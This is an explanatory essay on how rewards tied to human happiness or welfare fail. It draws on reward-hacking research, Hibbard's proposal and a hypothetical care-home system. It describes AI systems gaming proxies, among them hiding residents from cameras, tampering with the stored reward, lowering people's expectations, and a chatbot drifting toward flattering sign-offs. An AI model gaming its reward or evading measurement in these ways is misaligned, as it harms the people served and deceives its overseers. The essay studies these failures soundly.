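# How rewards defined by human happiness or welfare can fail

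## Rewarding a machine for human happiness

A designer who wants an AI system to be good for people can try rewarding it when people are happy and penalising it when they are not. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published a proposal of this kind in 2001, and AI researchers still propose rewards that draw on people's pleasure, pain, health and satisfaction. No instrument can measure happiness directly, so the designer has to pick a measurable stand-in, called a proxy, such as smiles or satisfaction ratings, and hope that it rises and falls with happiness.

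### Reward functions and intended goals

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a program by trial and error. At each step, the program receives information about its surroundings, takes an action, and gets back a number called the reward. Training makes an action more likely when high rewards tend to follow it. The goal is to maximize the total reward over time, so a program can learn to take actions that bring a low reward now but larger ones later.

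The number comes from a reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the implemented reward function as an object, typically a program on a nearby computer, that converts information about the state of the world into a real number. Their running example is a small grid in which an agent (the program that chooses the actions) pushes rocks and diamonds about. The reward at time t is

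R(t) = diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area

When the goal area holds three diamonds and one rock, the agent receives a reward of 2 at that step, and another 2 at the next step if nothing moves. Its objective is the expected sum R(1) + R(2) + … + R(m) over an episode of m steps, which doesn't include the reason anyone wanted diamonds.

The intended goal is what the designer wants the system to bring about, whether or not anyone has written it down. The standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning assumes that the designer can assign rewards to states of the world so that collecting the most reward means completing the task. Everitt and colleagues question that assumption and distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually receives. On the grid, the two rewards easily match because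 a program can count diamonds without error.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot could collect that reward by disabling its own vision, covering messes with something it cannot see through, or hiding from the people who would point out new ones. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a similar case from practice, in which a robotic gripper, from 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped it.

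In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues examine when an incomplete proxy is safe. They call a proxy unhackable if a change in behaviour that raises its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. This is a weak requirement, since the true reward need not rise with the proxy. Yet they show that proxies made by leaving terms out of the true reward, or by ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes, usually fail to meet it. A designer who rewards smiles because they are one part of a good life therefore has no general guarantee that more smiles will not harm the rest of that life.

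Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward that depends only on the current state and action. DeepMind (2021) gives the example of a robot that should circle an obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Such a reward cannot rank those two behaviours above all others, because whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already moving. The reward fails even though the designer knows exactly what she wants and can measure everything relevant to it, neither of which is true for human happiness.

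### Hibbard's proposal

In the *Computer Graphics* column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years and asked what would make them safe to live with. The familiar answer was Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being and require it to obey orders. Hibbard thought that laws were inevitably ambiguous and took judgement to apply, and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would search its own laws for loopholes as a lawyer might. He argued that learning always needs values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, and that emotions serve as these values in people. He therefore proposed that designers choose a machine's emotions instead of its laws, and that they make it love people, so that it wants them to be happy and to prosper.

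Hibbard proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learn into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness gives the complex machines positive reinforcement and unhappiness gives them negative reinforcement. In present-day terms, the simple machine is a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, and its output is the complex machine's reward. Hibbard also wanted the machines to learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict prices, and to treat the predictions as values. Predictions of health and wealth could be used in the same way.

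In the column, Hibbard already warned that rewarding a machine for maximising average happiness might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. For example, if three people have happiness scores of 8, 8 and 2 on a ten-point scale, their average is 6, but if the third person dies, the average rises to 8. Hibbard offered a better model, a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed. He also argued against giving machines any values in their own interests, even a wish for human company, since some people prefer to be left alone.

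Seven years later, Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, restated the idea as a bargain in which a mind that receives far more than normal human intelligence must value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. He preferred people's own expressions of happiness to a complicated formula for well-being, because they leave each person free to say what is good for him or her. But he now specified "long-term life satisfaction rather than short-term euphoria" and added several rules for combining many people's happiness into one reward.

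One rule concerns discounting, which means counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. A learner that multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay gives a reward ten steps away about 35% of its full weight. With a factor of 0.99, the weight is about 90%. Hibbard wanted the long term to count heavily, so that the machine would not learn to pander to short-term pleasure that leads to lasting unhappiness. He also wanted unhappiness to count for more than happiness, which would direct effort to the people who are worst off and protect minorities from a contented majority. Dead people would count as maximally unhappy. In the example above, with zero as the lowest score, the third person's death now lowers the average from 6 to about 5.3.

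Most of these rules govern how a machine adds up happiness once it has recognised it. To recognise happiness, Hibbard's machine would learn to classify humans and their emotions according to the general human consensus, and would keep relearning as human minds changed. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the classifier. Yudkowsky, in *Happiness maximizer*, expects much to go wrong with this sort of training. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, withdrew the idea because he had concluded that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy.

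### Human signals in current proposals

Researchers still propose rewards of this general kind. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They write that current language models typically learn from human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an answer without waiting to see its consequences. A system trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would replace or supplement these ratings with "grounded" rewards, which are signals that come from the environment after the system has acted.

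They name 23 quantities that could supply such signals. Several concern people's bodies and feelings (hunger, pleasure and pain, and health metrics), while likes and visits record what people do. Many others are economic (cost, profit, sales, income, stocks and economic indicators) or measure performance (productivity, error rates, exam results, success, yields, accuracy and efficiency). The rest are climate metrics, power, distance, speed and energy consumption. Happiness is not on the list, but elsewhere in the chapter they suggest that users could report whether a cake was tasty, how tired they feel after exercise or how much a headache hurts, and that a health assistant's reward could be based on resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels.

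Silver and Sutton sketch a reward function in which a neural network takes in the system's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. If the user asks to become fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system optimises these measured signals from day to day, and the user's reports of satisfaction adjust which signals the network selects and how it weighs them. Silver and Sutton expect this to catch many badly chosen rewards by trial and error before much harm is done, but they say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". A signal such as heart rate is "grounded" in the sense that it comes from the environment, which does not make it a good guide to how the person feels.

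Working systems already use such signals on a small scale. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) describes a robot whose reward is the sum of a game score and an emotion score, each between −1 and 1. The robot estimates the player's emotional state from facial expressions, which it classifies as angry, happy or neutral, and from peaks in the skin's electrical response.

Meta tried something closer to Hibbard's two stages on a commercial chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. They trained a classifier on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then used its prediction as one of three rewards for a language model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They called the hearts a proxy and had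 some evidence for choosing it. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

In a live test, the model with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and the model with a weight three times as large received 28% more. The replies became more positive and bubbly, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, which is probably why goodbyes raised the reward. Users gave the extra hearts freely, but the count does not show whether they were more satisfied.

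### The care-home example

Suppose that a care home installs a system to improve the lives of its residents. The system plans activities, sets the lighting and music, talks with residents through a speaker, and recommends changes in care to the staff. Cameras watch the common rooms. A classifier gives each resident in view a happiness score between 0 and 1, and once a minute a program averages the scores and stores the result as the system's reward. Five links lead from what the designer cares about to the number that trains the system:

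1. **Welfare:** how well a resident's life is going, which is the intended goal.
2. **Expression:** what the resident's face, voice and posture show.
3. **Camera image:** the part of that expression that the camera records.
4. **Classifier score:** the number that the classifier computes from the image.
5. **Stored reward:** the averaged number in the computer's memory, from which the system learns.

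Most of the time, the five may change together: a resident enjoys a visit, smiles in view of a camera, and gets a high score, and the stored reward goes up. But each can also change independently of the one before it. A resident with Parkinson's disease may be content without smiling, and another may smile only to be polite to the nurse. A camera misses anyone sitting behind a pillar.

The classifier also depends on people. Since the 1970s researchers have been able to describe faces in detail using the psychologist Paul Ekman's catalogue of 44 units of facial movement. Soon after Hibbard's column, the Los Angeles Times' *A Human Touch for Machines* described researchers training computers on video to recognise these units. An emotion-recognition model, *Facial-R1* (2025), learns partly from the units and partly from a reward of 1 when the emotion it names matches the label in the data and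 0 when it does not. A classifier trained this way for the care home would learn to match the labels, and the resident's own view of what they felt would count only as far as the labels captured it.

Averaging brings back the problem Hibbard noticed in 2001. Four residents with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 produce a reward of 0.65. If the system persuades the fourth to spend the afternoon in her room, where there is no camera, the reward rises to 0.8 even though nobody is happier.

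The cameras, the classifier, the averaging program and the wiring between them make up the measurement channel, through which the state of the world becomes a reward. A system trained on that reward can fail the residents in three ways:

- **A mis-defined term:** the definition of "happy", whether someone wrote it down or the classifier learned it, covers the wrong cases, for instance by counting every polite smile.
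- **An ungrounded term:** the internal symbol for "happy" is not reliably tied to the residents' happiness, so that the score may follow the sunlight in the day room instead.
- **Control of the reward:** the system takes over the process that produces its reward, for example by writing a high number straight into the stored file.

Stuart Armstrong, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), named the same three causes in 2019 when he considered how a system with a "make humans happy" reward might misbehave. He added that in practice the causes overlap a good deal and can't always be separated.

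## What "happiness" and "welfare" could mean in a reward

Before training the care home's classifier, someone has to decide what a high score should stand for. People call a resident happy when she is enjoying her lunch, when she thinks her life has gone well, and sometimes simply when she has got what she wanted. Philosophers use the word welfare, or well-being, for how good a life is for the person living it. Their main accounts identify it with pleasure, satisfaction with one's life, getting what one desires, or having several different goods. Which account is right matters a great deal once a system raises one of these quantities as far as it can, though it rarely matters in ordinary life, where a resident with good food, good company and no pain does well on all of them.

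### Pleasure and the experience machine

On the pleasure account, which philosophers call hedonism, a life is good to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Written as a reward:

welfare = sum, over all people and all moments, of (pleasure − pain)

AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a section of Dan Hendrycks's textbook, cites a calculation by the psychologist Paul Bloom. If the present moment lasts about three seconds, a seventy-year life has about half a billion waking moments. A strict maximiser would fill each of them with the most intense pleasure a nervous system can produce. The source of the pleasure doesn't affect the total, so the maximiser would use whatever is fastest, probably drugs or electrodes, rather than friends, work or music. Human wireheading means producing pleasure in people by drugs or direct stimulation instead of through their lives.

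Most people dislike that prospect, and the philosopher Robert Nozick based an argument on this reaction. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they believed that everything was really happening. If only experiences mattered, nobody would have a reason to refuse. Yet most people who consider the offer have little desire to plug in, and Nozick concluded that they care about things besides how life feels from the inside, such as contact with reality.

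Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this explanation by reversing the offer. In his scenario, as retold by The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. Someone who values reality for its own sake should say yes. De Brigard told some respondents that life outside was worse than the life they knew, and others that it was better. In one version, he said only that it was nothing like their life so far. Reality appealed less to people when choosing it meant their lives would change.

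De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has. The same bias would explain why people refuse Nozick's machine, so their refusal would not be evidence that they value reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as a second possible cause and points to people who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a wider revisionist trend that has weakened philosophers' confidence in Nozick's argument.

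Another philosopher, Basil Smith, doubted that the preference for the status quo is a bias. *Experience machine experiments* takes up his suggestion that De Brigard's result could come from a sensible wish to keep relationships, since unplugging would cut people off from everyone they know. Smith also objected that De Brigard had surveyed only students.

If De Brigard is right, people's reluctance to enter the experience machine is weak evidence against hedonism, but that doesn't make hedonism true. Whether or not he is right, people object to being moved out of the lives they have. A system that maximised pleasure would move them anyway, because it wouldn't count their consent.

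### Wanting and liking

Electrodes may fail even by the hedonist's standard. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats trigger a small shock by pressing a lever. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, reports that the rats pressed the lever without rest and would cross an electrified grid to reach it. They lost interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early.

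Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, later gave some of his patients buttons that worked in a similar way. One patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old man whom Heath was trying to "cure" of depression and homosexuality. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, he pressed the button about 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath reported that the stimulation gave the man "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth".

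The repeated pressing shows that something drove the rats and the patient to press again, but not that they enjoyed it. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, distinguish wanting a reward, which a large and widely distributed brain system generates, from liking it, which comes from a smaller set of "hedonic hotspots". An animal can want a reward without liking it much, and so work hard for something that gives it little pleasure. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* adds that several brain mechanisms once thought to produce pleasure turned out not to cause it.

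B-19's case fits either reading. Kent Berridge said in the BBC's *The science of addiction* that the electrodes made the man feel "very, very sexually aroused" and compelled to masturbate. Arousal and compulsion sound more like wanting than contentment. Heath's account does mention pleasure, although Heath was running the treatment. B-19 may well have felt some pleasure, but the 1,500 presses don't measure how much.

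A designer who measures pleasure by how hard people work to get more of something, for example by counting clicks or return visits, could therefore build a system that produces cravings. Yampolskiy mentions a common belief that direct brain stimulation is the most pleasurable experience possible, but the distinction between wanting and liking gives a reason to doubt it. This objection might not apply to an electrode aimed at the hedonic hotspots, though Nozick's still would.

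### Happiness and expectation

Some researchers have tried to write a formula for happiness at a given moment. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this for artificial agents, setting aside whether such agents feel anything. They argued that an agent's happiness cannot simply be its reward. If a programmer adds 5 to every reward an agent will ever receive, every option improves equally and the agent's best actions stay the same. Its total reward rises without limit, yet nothing about its situation has improved. They proposed this instead:

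happiness(t) = r(t) + γ·V(after) − V(before)

Here r(t) is the reward the agent has just received, V is its estimate of future rewards, and γ is the discount factor. The agent is happy when this number is positive and unhappy when it is negative. Daswani and Leike give the example of Mary, an airline passenger who gets a free drink just as the pilot announces that the engines have failed. The drink slightly increases r, but her estimate of future rewards drops sharply, so she is unhappy overall.

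When there is no future to consider, the formula reduces to outcome minus expectation. A resident who expects an afternoon worth 10 and gets one worth 10 scores 0. If the system leads her to expect 2 and then gives her 6, she scores 4, although her afternoon was worse. A system that maximised this difference would have an incentive to lower people's expectations beforehand.

The full formula removes some of that reason, because it also counts the moment she hears the bad news. Her estimate falls from 10 to 2 at that moment, which scores about −8 when γ is close to 1. The afternoon then adds 4, for a total of −4, the same as if the system had said nothing and given her 6. Over a whole episode, the changes in expectation cancel out, leaving the total reward minus what she expected at the start. The trick therefore raises the total only if the moment she hears the bad news isn't scored. In the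 care home, the system could arrange this by telling her over the speaker in her bedroom, where there is no camera.

Daswani and Leike also prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because its lucky and unlucky moments average out. They compare this to the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. This would be hard to accept as an account of welfare, because a resident who knows that her care home is excellent would score the same on average as one who knows that hers is terrible.

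People's own reports do depend on expectations, though less simply. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices they asked how happy the person was at that moment. The equation that best fitted the answers was:

happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

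Each sum runs over the trials j up to the present one. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV is the average payoff of the gamble, if the person chose to gamble, and RPE (reward prediction error) is the actual payoff minus that average. The weights w₁ to w₃ show how much each term matters, and w₀ is a baseline. In this equation γ is a forgetting factor. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials earlier had only about 8% of the effect of a pound just won.

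All three weights were positive on average, so the prospect of a good gamble lifted people's mood before they knew the result. Daswani and Leike give the weights as 0.52, 0.35 and 0.8. Ignoring the baseline and earlier trials, someone who expects 10 from a gamble and gets 10 scores 0.35 × 10 = 3.5. Someone who expects 2 and gets 6 scores 0.35 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.9. The person with the worse outcome still scores higher, but because anticipation is itself pleasant, the gap is 0.4 instead of the 4 it would be if happiness were only the outcome minus the expectation.

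Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern of weights in a smartphone game with 18,420 players. Despite the large sample, the smartphone data don't clearly favour this equation over the alternatives. When Daswani and Leike reanalysed the data, the equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with people's reports, compared with 0.56 for their own formula and 0.59 for a model in which happiness is just recent reward. They called the comparison inconclusive because the average expected reward in the game was close to zero, so the models made similar predictions. In laboratory tests that separated the models better, Rutledge and colleagues found that happiness rose with the payoff of a gamble and fell with the payoff people had expected.

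A reward based on momentary reports would give a system little reason to make lasting improvements. In the first experiment, people's money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, while their average happiness went from 60 out of 100 to 54, a difference that could be due to chance. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, varied the size of rewards separately from their probability. Happiness followed surprises about how likely a reward was, and the size of the reward made no detectable difference to this. If that holds outside the laboratory, a system could keep the scores up by regularly giving people small, unexpected treats.

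### Life satisfaction

Hibbard's later proposal avoided this by rewarding long-term life satisfaction. *Between Pleasure and Contentment* draws the same line between two survey questions, "How happy are you right now?" and "How happy are you with your life in general?" The second gives a different quantity to maximise:

welfare = sum, over all people, of each person's rating of his or her life as a whole

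Someone can rate her life satisfaction highly during a painful week, for instance because she is proud of her children. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that life satisfaction might reflect momentary happiness added up over a long time. In their small sample, however, activity in the insula, a brain region, rose and fell with people's momentary happiness but was unrelated to their reported life satisfaction. A camera that detects passing moods may therefore reveal little about how satisfied people are with their lives.

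A strict maximiser of life satisfaction would try to raise the rating people give their lives, even if their lives didn't improve. People judge their lives partly by comparison, and the AI Safety Book notes that higher wages among the people around us can make us less satisfied with our own. The care-home system could raise a resident's rating by seating her with people who are worse off, or by not telling her about her neighbour's frequent visitors. It could also ask for ratings only after dessert, when residents are likely to be in a better mood.

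The usual defence is to count only the considered judgements people would make if they knew the relevant facts. That rules out the seating plan and the silence about visitors. But a questionnaire can't record such judgements directly, so the system would have to estimate what each person would say, and the designer would have to check the estimates.

### Desires and what people's ratings express

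Economists have mostly avoided measuring feelings. As the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* recounts, they came to associate "utility" with preferences and largely gave up on comparing how people feel. The corresponding account of welfare is that a life goes well when the person gets what he or she wants:

welfare = sum, over all desires, of strength × (1 if fulfilled, 0 if not)

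This account can explain what is wrong with the experience machine. If a woman wants to write a novel and the machine only makes her believe she has, her desire remains unfulfilled. The account handles patient B-19 less well. If each press of the button fulfilled a strong desire for one more pulse, he had 1,500 desires fulfilled in three hours, whether or not he enjoyed any of them. A strict maximiser would look for desires that are strong, frequent and easy to fulfil, and might create them if people didn't already have them.

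Many defenders of the account count only desires that people would keep if they were well informed and thinking clearly. That probably excludes B-19's desires, but it still includes those of a person who knows all the facts and most wants to count the blades of grass in a field. The AI Safety Book uses this example when it suggests that a life devoted to one's community might be better for someone even if it satisfies fewer of her preferences.

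People's desires are also hard to infer from their choices and ratings, because people often choose one thing for the sake of another. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

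In reinforcement learning, this is the difference between reward and value. The reward of a state is what it is worth in itself, while its value also includes the rewards expected to follow. Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to show how bad the results can be when a system treats one as the other. A common state has a reward of 0, an intermediate state has −1, and the goal has a large reward, M. The agent usually has to wait a long time in the common state before it can move to the intermediate state. There it can either stay or go on to the goal, which sends it back to the common state.

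Suppose M is 100 and the agent waits 98 steps on average. Each round trip takes about 100 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, an average of 0.99 per step. Now suppose the designer's proxy gives the intermediate step a reward of 5, because people rate it well for leading to the goal. On the proxy, the round trip earns (5 + 100)/100 = 1.05 per step, but staying at the intermediate step earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this world.

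Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example mixing even a little value into the reward has the same effect, if M is large enough and the wait is long enough. They also show how this mixing can arise. In a common method of reward learning, people compare two short pieces of behaviour, and the program treats the one they prefer as having more reward. If both pieces start from the same state and last one step, people who think ahead will choose the one with the more promising end point. With unlimited data of this kind, the program learns the value function and uses it as the reward.

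Something similar has happened in practice. Borja Ibarz and colleagues used a learned reward to train an agent on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the agent stayed at the top of a ladder that a player has to pass on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. A system that learned to treat each short success as the goal could repeat the first exercise indefinitely, especially since a cured patient would stop coming. Reward learning can pick up value instead of reward well beyond the three-state world, but Marklund and colleagues prove only for that world that the confusion leads to the worst outcome. They also say their strict definition of the confusion is probably too narrow for real settings.

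The same could happen with the care home's ratings. A resident may give her physiotherapy 9 out of 10 because she hopes to walk in the garden by spring. If the system treats the 9 as a measure of how good the session was in itself, it has an incentive to schedule more sessions but no particular incentive to get her walking. Asking how she feels right now would not fully separate the session's own value from her hope of walking, because in Rutledge and colleagues' equation the expected payoff of a gamble already raises momentary happiness.

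### A list of goods

The last account holds that several things make a life better, whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. The AI Safety Book's examples include happiness, achievement, friendship, aesthetic experience and knowledge. The simplest way to turn the list into a reward is a weighted sum:

welfare = a × happiness + b × friendship + c × knowledge + …

A weighted sum doesn't guarantee a balanced life. Suppose happiness and friendship have equal weights, and an hour of the system's effort produces either two units of happiness or one of friendship. An hour spent on happiness adds twice as much to the sum as an hour spent on friendship, so a strict maximiser spends every hour on happiness and the residents end up with no friends. Multiplying the goods instead of adding them avoids this. Ten units split equally give 5 × 5 = 25, while ten units of one good and none of the other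 give 10 × 0 = 0. But if knowledge is one of the goods, a resident who has lost nearly all of hers to dementia has a welfare close to zero however happy she is, which seems badly wrong.

The list also has to be complete, because a system may sacrifice any good that the designer leaves off. Skalse and colleagues' results on incomplete proxies apply directly here. One proposal is to include autonomy, the ability to shape one's own life, so that the system could rarely count an imposed experience as an improvement. The AI Safety Book calls this plausible but notes that if nothing counts as good for people unless they choose it and are happier for it, it is unclear whether the list still contains several independent goods.

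### Turning answers into numbers

Suppose the designer settles on one account and asks people directly. Surveys usually offer ordered answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", which somebody has to convert into numbers. In the care home's east wing, all three residents answer "pretty happy". In the west wing, one answers "not too happy" and two answer "very happy". If the answers count as 1, 2 and 3, the east wing averages 2 and the west wing 2.33, so the west wing scores as happier.

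Those numbers assume that the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is the same size as the next one. If the first step is bigger, the right numbers might be 0, 7 and 10. The east wing then averages 7 and the west wing 6.67, so their ranking reverses. Both sets of numbers keep the answers in the same order, and the answers alone can't show which set is right.

Bond and Lang (2019) showed in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that this problem is general. Without further assumptions, such answers can establish which of two groups is happier on average only under conditions so strong that real data are unlikely ever to meet them. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected those conditions. Standard statistical models avoid this problem by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of happiness, but a different, equally permissible shape can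 reverse their findings.

A finding that can be reversed in principle may still be reliable in practice if reversing it requires an implausible scale. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) measure how far a scale departs from equal steps, from 0 when all the steps are equal to 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. The 0, 7, 10 scale above scores 0.4. In their experiments, many people used scales with nearly equal steps, and extreme departures were rare. They then reproduced the results of 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals. About 60% of the results could change sign if any scale that preserves the order of the answers is allowed, but only about 25% could under a plausible scale.

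This is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know whether unemployment makes people less happy, but less so for someone designing a reward, because a maximiser has to trade one thing against another. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the size of unemployment's effect relative to income's varied substantially even under plausible scales. A system might therefore correctly treat both jobs and money as good for people and still be far wrong about how much money makes up for a lost job.

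The median, or middle answer, avoids the problem of unequal steps because it depends only on the order of the answers. It is "pretty happy" in the east wing and "very happy" in the west wing on any scale. But a system rewarded for the median could ignore the unhappy resident in the west wing, as long as the other two stayed very happy. Using the median also requires "very happy" to mean the same thing to different people, which Kaiser and Lepinteur treat as a separate problem.

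### Total and average happiness

Even with a perfect scale, the designer has to combine many people's scores. The two obvious choices are the total and the average, which can rank outcomes differently when the system's actions affect how many people there are. In the table, 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Population | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 8 | 80 | 8 |
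| 1,000 people at 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 person at 9 | 9 | 9 |

A system that maximises the total would choose the thousand lives barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the general version of this the repugnant conclusion. For any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living has a higher total.

A welfare maximiser might not use its resources to benefit people at all. The AI Safety Book discusses "super-beneficiaries", possible digital minds with a superhuman capacity for well-being. They might think much faster than humans, feel more intense pleasure, never get bored, and need only cheap electricity. If such minds are possible, the same resources would add more to total welfare when used for them than for humans, and a strict maximiser would have no reason to keep supporting humans.

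A system that maximises average happiness would choose the outcome with a single person with a happiness of 9. It could raise the average by preventing the birth of anyone likely to be less happy than average, or by letting unhappy people die, which Hibbard warned about in 2001. His later rule of counting the dead as maximally unhappy stops the system from raising the average through deaths, but not from raising it by preventing births.

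If the system cannot affect who exists, the total and the average rank the available options in the same order, because the total is just the average multiplied by a fixed number. A care home could come close to this by scoring a fixed list of residents and giving anyone who dies the lowest score instead of removing them from the list. Neither measure would protect individuals, though, because both would rise if one resident were made miserable and nine others together gained slightly more than that resident lost. Hibbard gave extra weight to unhappiness for this reason.

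### Using an imperfect measure

These problems all come from pushing a measure to its maximum, which most choices don't require. The AI Safety Book defends what it calls wellbeing functions, programs that score how an action or situation affects people's well-being. Researchers trained one on people's ratings of short written scenarios. In one scenario, a train is heading towards three people, and pulling a lever would make it hit one person on another track instead. The function scored pulling the lever at −4.6 and leaving it alone at −7.9.

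In the book's more practical example, a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for a challenge. Alexa suggested a dare it had found on the internet, which was to plug a charger halfway into a socket and touch the exposed prongs with a coin. The wellbeing function gives touching the prongs a score of −6, low enough for a program to reject the suggestion. A severe electric shock is bad on every account of welfare, so we can tell that the low score is right without choosing between pleasure and desire.

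The scores are less convincing when compared across scenarios. Touching the prongs scores −6, worse than the −4.6 for sending a train into someone. A system that added up such numbers over a whole city would make some terrible trade-offs. But the order within each scenario is sensible, and that is what matters for an ordinary choice between a few options.

The AI Safety Book suggests a use that fits this strength. An agent keeps its normal task and estimates the reward for each action. A separate "artificial conscience" uses a wellbeing function to check the action's expected effect, and subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward if that effect falls below a threshold. For example, if a harmful action has an estimated reward of 10 and a harmless one has 8, a penalty of 5 lowers the harmful action's reward to 5, so the agent chooses the harmless one. The wellbeing function only has to recognise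 serious harm, so it doesn't need an exact scale or a choice between total and average wellbeing.

The check works less well as the agent gets better at searching, because an agent that considers millions of actions is more likely to find a harmful one that the function wrongly scores above the threshold. The check also doesn't prevent milder harms. For example, telling a resident that her visitor has probably forgotten her, an hour before he arrives, might never score low enough to trigger the penalty.

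## Learning happiness from examples: the dispute over smiling faces

A designer who can't define happiness can let a program learn a definition from examples. Staff at the care home could watch thousands of short video clips and label each resident "happy" or "not happy", and training would adjust the program until its outputs matched their labels. This is supervised learning, and Hibbard's 2001 proposal relied on something similar.

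In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligent machine with such a classifier built in would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected by email, and the two argued on public mailing lists. Yudkowsky (2008) later set out his side at greater length in *Magical Categories*.

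His argument has four premises. Many rules fit any set of labelled examples. The examples don't determine which of those rules a program will learn. The rule people have in mind depends on their values. Finally, a powerful system will create cases nobody has labelled.

### Counting the rules

There are four possible images with two pixels, each black or white. A rule for "smile" assigns yes or no to each image, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. If someone labels two of the images, four rules agree with both labels. For each of the other two images, two of these four rules assign yes and two assign no.

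Yudkowsky did the same count for a black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side. It has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. There are 2^(2^65536) possible rules for sorting those images into smiles and non-smiles. Each new label halves the number of rules that still fit, but a million labels only reduce the exponent from 2^65536 to 2^65536 − 1,000,000.

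A program with no preference among the remaining rules would therefore have to see every possible image. Any program that learns from fewer examples must favour some rules over others, for instance simple ones over complicated ones. This preference, called its inductive bias, determines how the program handles new images, and it may not favour the rule the designer has in mind.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with two small datasets. The first contains the labelled examples: three smiles marked positive, and various frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked negative. The second contains things the machine meets after it has become superintelligent, including galaxies, miniature factories and molecular smiley faces. At least two rules fit all the labels:

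| Item | Label in training | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human smiles | smile | smile | smile |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | not a smile | not a smile | not a smile |
| A new human smile | none | smile | smile |
| Galaxies and tiny factories | none | not a smile | not a smile |
| Molecular smiley faces | none | not a smile | smile |

Hibbard wanted rule A. Nothing in the first four rows favours it over rule B.

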